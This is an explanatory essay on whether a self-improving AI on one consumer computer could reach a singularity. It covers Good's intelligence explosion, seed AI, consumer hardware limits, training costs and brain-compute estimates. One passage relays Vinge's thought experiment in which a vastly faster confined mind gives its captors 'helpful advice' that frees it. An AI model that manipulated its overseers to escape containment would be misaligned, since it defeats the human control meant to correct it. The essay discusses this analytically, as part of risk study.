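# Could a Self-Improving AI on a Single Consumer Computer Reach a Technological Singularity?

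## What the question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. Most accounts of how one could begin involve an AI system that improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and eventually far exceeds human ability. Writers usually picture this happening in a large laboratory with thousands of processors. The question here is whether it could happen on one consumer computer, meaning a machine sold to private buyers, at most a high-end gaming PC with one graphics card or a top laptop or desktop. The AI can use only that machine's hardware and cannot rent or steal computing power elsewhere.

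### Good's argument

The standard statement of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists two forerunners, a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and a first version by Good himself from 1959.

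The three-sentence argument starts from a machine that is already far above human level. It leaves out how anyone would reach that level and how much each redesign would improve the machine. If the first redesign made the machine 10% better and each later gain were half the previous one, the machine would improve for ever but never become more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

Good's machine was also enormous. He expected it to need millions of units working in parallel and to control a multimillion-dollar computer and information-retrieval system. He priced a simulation of all the brain's neurons at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per neuron. He thought a machine might improve itself out of all recognition by "acquiring new equipment", and guessed that doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human intellect could make it ultraintelligent. A machine confined to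 one consumer computer can do neither. Good did make one remark that favours small hardware. Because neurons are unreliable and the brain spends much of its effort on redundancy, a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than a brain performs. He called this "just possible" and assumed the opposite for the rest of the paper.

### Singularity, seed AI, recursive self-improvement

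The word "singularity" entered the subject through mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

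Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to them. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of it in print. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller account, describing a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Both Ulam and Vinge used the word for an event in the world at large, so a brilliant machine would not necessarily cause one.

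Vinge also considered weaker hardware. He called it a "far-fetched possibility" that people could build a human equivalent on hardware less powerful than a brain, if they accepted a mind that was literally slow. He thought it much more likely that devising the software would take many false starts and experiments, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His reasoning involves two hardware requirements, one for running a mind and one for discovering how to make it, and the second may be much larger.

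The system that would set off the process is called a "seed AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: AI*, a message to an email discussion, that he had invented the term. It means an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The AI uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology and, with it, new infrastructure. On a home computer, the outcome depends largely on which of these happens first.

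The engine inside a seed AI is recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system makes itself, or a successor, better at making further improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described it as getting "better at getting better" and marked it off from two humbler things. Some software merely modifies itself, as a computer virus does when it scrambles its code to escape detection. Other software tunes its own performance while the underlying method stays the same, and the gains soon dwindle. His example of dwindling is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own code it might become 20% faster, on a second pass 3%, and after a few more passes nothing at all. (The figures are illustrative; he did not report a measurement.)

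Yampolskiy did not count extra hardware as recursive improvement, because a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Under this definition, confining an AI to one computer does not rule out recursive improvement, but it may greatly limit it in practice, because testing new software ideas takes computation.

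Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, described the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as what drives that process. They judged that no deployed system had convincingly achieved the strong, recursive form of self-improvement. If hardware stays fixed and all the gains come from better software, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion, the only kind a confined machine could undergo.

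### What limits a computer that runs AI

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a network's ability depends mostly on its parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each simple unit in the network influences others. Training finds good values for the parameters. A program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Inference means running the trained network with its parameters fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question.

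A neural network's learned abilities are stored in its parameters. Its source code is short, and editing it doesn't change what the network has learned. A seed AI built on a neural network would therefore differ somewhat from the one that was natural to imagine in 1999, a program editing its own source code. It could improve the code around its network with little computation, but a fundamentally better network usually requires more training.

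The machine's speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth matter most. Speed, measured in FLOP/s, is the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it can do each second. Memory capacity determines how many parameters it can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which those parameters can move from memory to the processor.

A hypothetical machine might have 100 trillion FLOP/s of computing power, 20 gigabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second. A language model with 10 billion parameters, at the common 16 bits each, would fill that memory and leave no room for the other data it needs to run. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, shrinks the model to 5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, usually with some loss of quality. The machine must read every parameter once to write one token (a word or a piece of one), so bandwidth limits the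 4-bit model to 200 tokens per second. The processor could handle the arithmetic for 5,000, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. It is therefore idle most of the time, unless the machine works on many texts at once and uses each read of the parameters for all of them.

A computer can easily run a model that it could not practically train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and a large training run covers trillions of tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that makes 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 190 years on the invented machine at full speed. Training also needs several times more memory than inference, because the program has to store extra numbers for each parameter while adjusting it.

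### Four claims that people run together

The weakest claim about an AI on a single consumer computer is that it can improve itself at all. A stronger claim is that it can reach human level, a still stronger one is that it can go far beyond human level, and the strongest is that it can bring about a singularity. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the next.

Yampolskiy's compiler can improve itself without a large computer. Once it can improve no further, it is still only a slightly faster compiler, so its success is not evidence that a program on the same machine could reach human-level intelligence.

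Human-level intelligence also does not automatically lead to anything higher. If Vinge's slow mind on weak hardware needs a month to do what a person does in a day, thirty years of running yields about one year of human-quality work. More speed would increase the amount of work, but perhaps not its quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

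Vinge addressed the last step with another thought experiment, in which you are locked in a house with only limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. One of their days is about 2,700 years to you. Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This assumes that the captors listen. A superhuman mind on an unconnected computer that nobody consults would not change history. Someone who proved that such a mind could exist on a home PC would still have to show how it could affect the world.

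Conversely, showing that a sealed machine could not transform the world does not rule out that it could become superhuman.

### Starting conditions

Much also depends on what the machine starts with, and the largest difference is between starting from scratch and starting with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run. Someone else's data centre has already done the computation that produced those parameters, so the owner of the invented machine above can download in an afternoon what that machine would take 190 years to compute. *Seed AI*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, is closer to the harder case of starting from scratch. It defines a seed AI as a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites itself up to human level or beyond without human intervention.

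The answer also depends on what data the computer starts with. A machine with the scientific literature on its disk can learn what people already know. A machine with no stored data can still learn anything it can check by computing, such as mathematics, board games or the speed of its own programs, but it cannot work out physical facts such as the boiling point of ethanol.

Contact with people also matters, because they can correct mistakes, suggest ideas and carry out experiments that a computer can't physically do. But if the owner supplies the good ideas, the result doesn't show that the machine could have found them. Yampolskiy classed a partnership of human scientists and AI as "indirect" recursive improvement and kept "direct" for a system that makes every change itself.

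Finally, the answer may depend on how long the machine is allowed to run. A century allows about 36,500 times as much computation as a day, which would greatly help any method that makes steady use of computation but would barely help some others. Yampolskiy described one method of self-improvement that considers every possible program up to some length and picks one that provably does better. It is certain to find a better program if one exists, but even at a length of 100 bytes there are more than 10²⁴⁰ candidates. A machine that checked a thousand trillion of them per second would get through about 3 × 10²⁴ in a century. A long deadline also makes it harder to credit the machine with a singularity, because other laboratories would keep working and somebody else's AI might transform the world before the machine finished.

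Even if each condition has only two settings, the question has sixteen versions. An optimist who imagines a downloaded model, a full disk, a helpful owner and a century of running time may not disagree with a sceptic who imagines an empty PC running for a weekend.

### The argument for "yes", and its denial

The case for "yes" is a chain of four premises:

1. Software with human-level ability fits on one consumer computer.
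2. Far better software than today's exists, in the mathematician's sense of "exists": there is such a program, small enough for the machine, whether or not anyone ever writes it.
3. A system on that computer could find this software by its own efforts, with each gain speeding the next.
4. One confined machine with such software would suffice to bring about a singularity.

Premises 1 and 2 concern what is physically possible. Premise 3 concerns what the machine could discover, and the search through all 100-byte programs shows that a program can exist and still be very hard to find. Good's argument mainly concerns premise 3. How likely the premises are to all hold is a separate question. Someone who gives premise 1 a 70% chance, and each later premise a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold, is left with only a 24% chance that they all hold.

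The acceleration in premise 3 makes the process an explosion. Without it, steady gains might still take a machine far above human level over centuries. Both the explosion and the slower climb would fail if progress stalled below that level.

The opposing claim is that a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, cannot happen on such a machine whatever the starting conditions. This is much stronger than doubting that a takeoff will happen, because someone who puts the chance at one in a million still thinks it is possible.

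Failed attempts alone cannot refute a "yes" answer, because the next program might succeed, though a long run of failures would make premise 3 harder to believe. Refuting it outright requires proof of a limit on what a home computer can do. Vinge described a possible limit that would have undermined his own forecast. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of his day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and we might never see a singularity. A firm result of that sort about consumer hardware would refute premise 1. Von Neumann suggested a different limit, a critical degree of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues have applied this idea to language models. If every program that fits on a home computer fell below the threshold, premise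 3 would fail in principle. But nobody has a measure of complexity that could be used to locate the threshold for a language model.

The claim that this cannot happen is easier to refute in theory, since a single machine that did it would be enough. Lesser results would remove some of the reasons for believing the claim. A human-level system running on a gaming PC would answer the objection that the hardware is too small. A program that improved itself on fixed hardware through many rounds, without outside help and with gains arriving faster each time, would answer the objection that such loops must level off. Neither result would answer a sceptic whose case rests on premise 4.

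## What one consumer computer can run and train

The strongest consumer computers of 2026 are gaming PCs, whose graphics cards do arithmetic very fast but have little memory, and Apple's top desktops, which have far more memory. The table below uses NVIDIA's specifications for its graphics cards and Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications for the desktops. The launch prices come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce RTX 50 Blackwell* for the cards and from *Apple's Mac Studio Gets M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips*, an article by the retailer GamerTech, for the desktops.

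| Machine | Speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 4090 (card only) | 165 trillion | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 450 W | $1,599 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (card only) | 209.5 trillion | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | not published | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | up to 480 W | from $2,499 (36 GB) |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | not published | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | up to 480 W | from $5,499 (96 GB) |

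In 2026, NVIDIA still called the RTX 5090 "the most powerful GeForce GPU ever made" on its product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*. NVIDIA also advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second there, sixteen times the figure in the table. The advertised rate is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, doubled for a feature that skips zeros, so it is a poor guide to the speed of ordinary training, which mostly uses 16-bit numbers.

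Apple publishes no FLOP/s figure. Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra* repeats the company's claim of "up to 4.3x faster AI performance" than the previous generation, which is of little use without a figure for that generation. Apple had also not yet announced a price for the 512 GB version, which GamerTech expected in late October 2026.

### Which models fit

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters, according to Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models. The parameters take up 568 GB at 16 bits each, more than any machine in the table can hold, but only 71 GB at 2 bits each, which a 96 GB Mac could hold.

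People do run the model this way. *DwarfStar* (Sanfilippo, 2026), also called ds4, is a free program for running a few large models on personal machines, and it offers a 2-bit version of V4 Flash for computers with 96 or 128 GB of memory. A copy of that file, hosted by andreaborio as *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 Q2 Imatrix*, takes up 86.7 GB, or about 2.4 bits per parameter, which is more than the calculation suggests.

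The extra comes from the model's design. V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. DwarfStar's 2-bit version shrinks only the experts. The parts that every token passes through keep their higher precision, because errors there would affect everything the model writes.

The loss of ability from such heavy compression is not well documented. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who wrote the program and created the Redis database, wrote in May 2026 that this was the first local model he had used for serious work he would normally take to Claude or GPT. But he was judging his own project and had not yet run the quality benchmarks he planned. For best results, Unsloth recommends a 103 GB version, at roughly 3 bits per parameter, and at least 110 GB of memory to run it, which rules out the 96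 GB machine.

A gaming card is much more cramped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked out the largest model that fits entirely in a card's own memory at 4 bits:

memory needed = parameters + cache + overhead

Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly over 4 bits, and about 2 GB of overhead. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the machine needn't recompute them for every new token. Epoch estimated that it takes 7 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. That leaves room for 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on an RTX 5090. Models that reason at length before answering need more cache. Epoch estimated 16 GB for a 20,000-token output, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

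At the same 0.54 bytes per parameter, a 512 GB Mac could hold roughly 900 billion parameters, with some room left for the cache. A model larger than the machine's memory can still run, because the program can leave some experts on the solid-state drive and load them when the router selects them. Sanfilippo describes running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger counterpart of V4 Flash, this way on a 128 GB MacBook as "experimental but usable for inspection and occasional work."

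Some newer models suit this approach even better. The later guide *ds4* (Sanfilippo, 2026) covers a version of Qwen3.8 Flash Next for Macs with 64 GB of memory. This version keeps about 45 GB of parameters in memory and reads another 102 GB of lookup tables from the drive. A computer can therefore run a model larger than its memory, though more slowly.

### How fast they run

Memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on how fast a model can write:

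tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a 20 GB model can generate at most 50 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 running the largest model that fits, at 21.6 GB, could reach 83 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models loosen this limit considerably. V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. If an M5 Max laptop with 614 GB/s of memory bandwidth had to read the whole 86.7 GB file for each token, it could write only 7 tokens per second. The 13 billion active parameters take up about 4 GB if they average 2.4 bits each, or 13 GB if they are all at 8 bits. Their actual size is probably between the two, which would limit the laptop to somewhere between 47 and 155 tokens per second.

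Sanfilippo measured 39 tokens per second with a short text on such a laptop. The speed fell to 28 when the cache already held about 65,000 tokens, partly because the machine has to read the cache as well as the parameters.

The same laptop processed a prompt at 790 tokens per second, twenty times faster than it generated text. The whole prompt is known in advance, so the processor can handle many tokens with each pass over the parameters. Sanfilippo also tested NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work with equally large but slower memory. The Spark processed prompts slightly faster than the laptop but generated only 18 tokens per second.

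Speculative decoding partly avoids this limit. A small helper model guesses up to five tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If several are right, one reading of the parameters yields several tokens. This works best on predictable text such as code. On other text, the checking can take more time than it saves.

Processing many texts at once also gets around the bandwidth ceiling, but memory limits how many fit. An RTX 5090 has enough arithmetic for about 2,600 tokens per second from a 40-billion-parameter model, thirty times what its bandwidth allows for a single text. To use that arithmetic, it would need to process about thirty texts at once, each with its own cache, and it has room for only one. A smaller model would leave room for more texts, so an AI confined to the card would have to choose between running one copy of a better model and several copies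 of a weaker one.

A laptop generating a single stream of text at 39 tokens per second produces 3.4 million tokens in 24 hours. A person would need about a week to read that much without stopping.

### How good they are

Epoch also compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. The small models trailed the overall leaders by an average of 6 to 12 months. Epoch estimated this lag by fitting a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measuring the average distance between the lines.

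The lag varied with the measure:

- 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning
- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that includes both of those tests
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one

In Epoch's data, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. This was close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024, but by the summer of 2025 the leading models had reached 85% or more.

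Epoch cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since it is harder to tune a model to thousands of strangers' questions than to a known benchmark, but it isn't proof because voters also reward a pleasant style.

Epoch's comparison is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only models that fit entirely in a card's memory, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. A Mac that can hold V4 Flash may well do better than the gaming card Epoch used.

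Epoch's data on gaming cards end in August 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis of open-weight models of every size finds that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models small enough for one gaming card cannot have a shorter lag on this index than open-weight models as a whole, so their lag is at least four months, but these data don't show how much longer it is.

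The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the leading models start to improve twice as fast, a model that stays eight months behind them falls further behind in ability.

### A year of training

All the models in these comparisons came out of data centres. To see what one card could train by itself, take the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion FLOP/s and assume that it achieves 40% of this in practice, because processors lose time waiting for data. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so:

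2.095 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per year

Running at full power, the card would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours over that year. The table compares the computation it could do in a year with Epoch's estimates of the computation used to train some well-known models.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Years on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 7,900 |
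| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 25,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 190,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (open-weight) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 1,800 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 2,200 |

Epoch has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their makers don't publish enough information.

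The 40% is an assumption, but even at 100% of its 16-bit speed, the card would need about 3,200 years to match GPT-4's training. If someone found a way to train entirely with 4-bit arithmetic, and the card ran nonstop at the full speed NVIDIA advertises, it would still take 200 years.

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are imperfect guides to how much computation is needed, since a clever designer could reach the same ability with less. Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on Epoch's index, close to Grok 4's 147.4, with about a hundredth of the estimated training computation. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Even so, training Qwen3-235B on the card would take about 1,800 years. Training a similar model in one year would require software about 1,800 times more efficient, so the prospect of a singularity depends heavily on how fast software improves.

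Memory also limits training. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including a precise copy of the parameter and running averages that guide its adjustment. At that rate, 32 GB holds at most 2 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because training also needs working space. Some techniques save memory but usually make training slower. At six operations per parameter per token, a year's compute budget would train a 2-billion-parameter model on about 220 billion tokens.

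Training a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the card can do in about four hours, so it could complete about 2,200 such runs in a year. An AI on a home PC could therefore test many ideas for better training methods on very small models, but it could not directly check whether the promising ones still worked at the size of GPT-4.

### What a downloaded model brings with it

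The machine could instead start with a model that has already been trained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 65 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a 96 GB Mac. Training it would have taken an RTX 5090 about 1,900 years. Epoch's data do not include a figure for V4 Flash, but its 13 billion active parameters suggest that each trillion tokens of training would take the same card about 30 years.

A home computer that starts with an open-weight model relies on training computation that it could never have done itself. This doesn't break the confinement rule, which only bars the machine from using outside computing power while it runs. But if a gaming PC turned a downloaded model into something far above human level, that would show only that one consumer computer can get there from an existing model, not whether it could do so from scratch.

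Besides inheriting parameters, small models often learn from text that larger models have written, a method called distillation. In May 2025 DeepSeek used its much larger R1 model to train an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch's data. GPT-4 scored 31% in 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model's own training budget does not include the computation used to train the larger model, though the small model benefits from it.

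GPT-5.5 also helped build DwarfStar, the software that runs the models. Sanfilippo wrote that he couldn't have built it in a week without GPT-5.5, though he and other people led the work.

### Fine-tuning

A computer that is too slow to train a large model from scratch can still fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of new examples. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take the RTX 5090 about 180 years. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take about an hour and a half, because the arithmetic per token is the same but there are a million times fewer tokens.

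Adjusting every parameter would still take too much memory, since 8 billion parameters at 16 bytes each come to 128 GB. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small addition to them. Parameters are arranged in large grids, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million. LoRA trains two narrow grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two narrow grids hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the original. Because the original parameters don't change, the program can also keep them at 4 bits each, so all 8 billion take up a little over 4 GB.

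An addition this small can teach a model a new format, a specialised task or a better habit of checking its work, but it is much less suited to adding broad knowledge that the model's first training lacked. It also cannot change the model's basic design. A new design usually requires training new parameters, which is again limited by the budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per year.

If the model writes its own training examples, writing them may take longer than training on them. Memory bandwidth limits the 8-billion-parameter model to about 415 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 when it writes one text at a time, so 10 million tokens would take nearly seven hours. The model is small enough to leave memory for writing several texts at once, which would shorten that time. But the machine also has to check which examples are good, and may have to discard most of them.

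Waiting for someone else to release a better model is much easier than improving one on a consumer computer. In Epoch's data, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card gained about 125 LM Arena rating points per year, compared with 80 for the best models overall. A self-improving AI on the same card would have to improve faster than that to be more useful to its owner than downloading a new model occasionally.

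## How much computation human-level intelligence needs

The first premise of the "yes" case is that software with human-level ability fits on one consumer computer. This is hard to test without the software, so most estimates start from the human brain, a physical system that can do science on about 20 watts. If the brain's abilities come from the computation it performs, that much computation is enough for human-level intelligence. An RTX 5090 graphics card draws nearly thirty times as much power as a brain, so the uncertainty is whether it can do enough useful arithmetic and hold enough information.

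The roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to forecast that cheap machines would have the processing power and memory of a brain in the 2020s.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a much more detailed attempt. Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for it. His shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses an analogy to explain how the brain can inform an estimate. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and only one other bridge crosses the river. If that bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough for yours, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. If it is steel, you first have to work out how many bricks can replace a given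 amount of steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because it doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, and most of the uncertainty comes from converting what it does into floating-point operations.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relied most on what he called the mechanistic method. Neurons send each other electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its connections with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The cost is then roughly:

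FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second in total. One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

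The same range allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s to model whether each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires. Carlsmith thought it would probably cover learning too, though he was less sure. He also looked at signals that the formula omits, such as chemicals that drift through the brain and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only about double.

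Other assumptions give very different estimates. One research group built a neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and Carlsmith noted that scaling up its computation to the whole brain could suggest 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modeling each one may be unnecessary. An engineer also wouldn't have to use slow cells or fit everything inside a skull, as evolution did. Carlsmith found the reasons to go below his range more convincing than the reasons to go above it.

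Carlsmith checked the result in other ways. An image-recognition network that handles ten pictures per second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He guessed what fraction of the brain does the same job and how much better the brain is at it, then scaled up to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called these guesses "very made-up". A looser check uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could still take more than that, because the brain may not work through anything like ordinary FLOP.

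Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stressed how little neuroscientists know about how brains process information. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. This failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know which details matter, but it is weaker evidence that brains need enormous computing power, since simulating 302 neurons would take little computing power even at a million FLOP/s each.

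A shortage of FLOP/s makes a human-level mind slower without ruling it out. If such a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human speed, that is about five times the 16-bit speed of an RTX 5090. On that card, it would think at about a fifth of human speed, assuming it fitted in memory and used the processor perfectly. If it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a day's thinking would take about sixteen months under the same assumptions.

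### One graphics card

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks one gaming card is probably enough. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, started from Carlsmith's formula and lowered several of the numbers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for human-level AI.)

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
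| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | closer to 0.1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes traced the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several quantities up. The calculation also treated every neuron as if it had the thousands of synapses found on the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

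The number of FLOP per spike matters more, because it accounts for a factor of 100 of the thousandfold difference at the top of the range. Byrnes pointed to a model of cortical neurons in which the synapses do little more than simple logic, checking whether several inputs arrive together. If that is most of what synapses do, even one FLOP per spike is generous. He suspected they do other things as well, so this is only suggestive.

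He also argued that a programmer wouldn't need to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far more computation. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. A programmer trying to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3 GHz PC, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher. Looser imitations that still played the games ran on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

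By this reasoning, a program that used the brain's methods without its cells might need about 100 times less computation. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't justified the size of this factor, and he didn't apply it to his headline figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he called "a very conservative upper bound". An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and twice that on 16-bit numbers.

He gave two probabilities:

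- 75% that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, is enough for human-level AGI at human speed
- 85% that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for human-level AGI at 20% of human speed or more

By "human-level" he meant able to do original science as well as John von Neumann, a much higher standard than matching an average person. The estimates cover running such a system, not training it. He also assumed that the method had been widely known for three years, giving people time to make the software efficient. That work would take less time if AI systems helped and more if only a few people knew the method. For the 2033 machine, he assumed that the chip industry would carry on as usual.

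Byrnes's main worry was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute-force computation. This would undermine a forecast about the software people actually write, but it matters less for the premise that suitable software can exist, because that premise sets no deadline and doesn't require human speed. Someone who accepts his 75% should therefore give the premise a probability of at least 75%. But his number is, as he presented it, a personal judgement about brains, which nobody fully understands.

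### Does a mind fit in memory?

Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, about 200 times the memory of the largest Mac Studio. Byrnes argued that a mind needs far less memory, because most of those synapses don't hold separate pieces of information.

His estimate started from GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that it would compress to about 100 GB with little loss, and that it contained 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person has. One person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up 1 GB. He thought that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex might hold 10 GB. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

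That comes to one bit per thousand synapses. Byrnes suggested some reasons the brain might be so wasteful. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do the brain's calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

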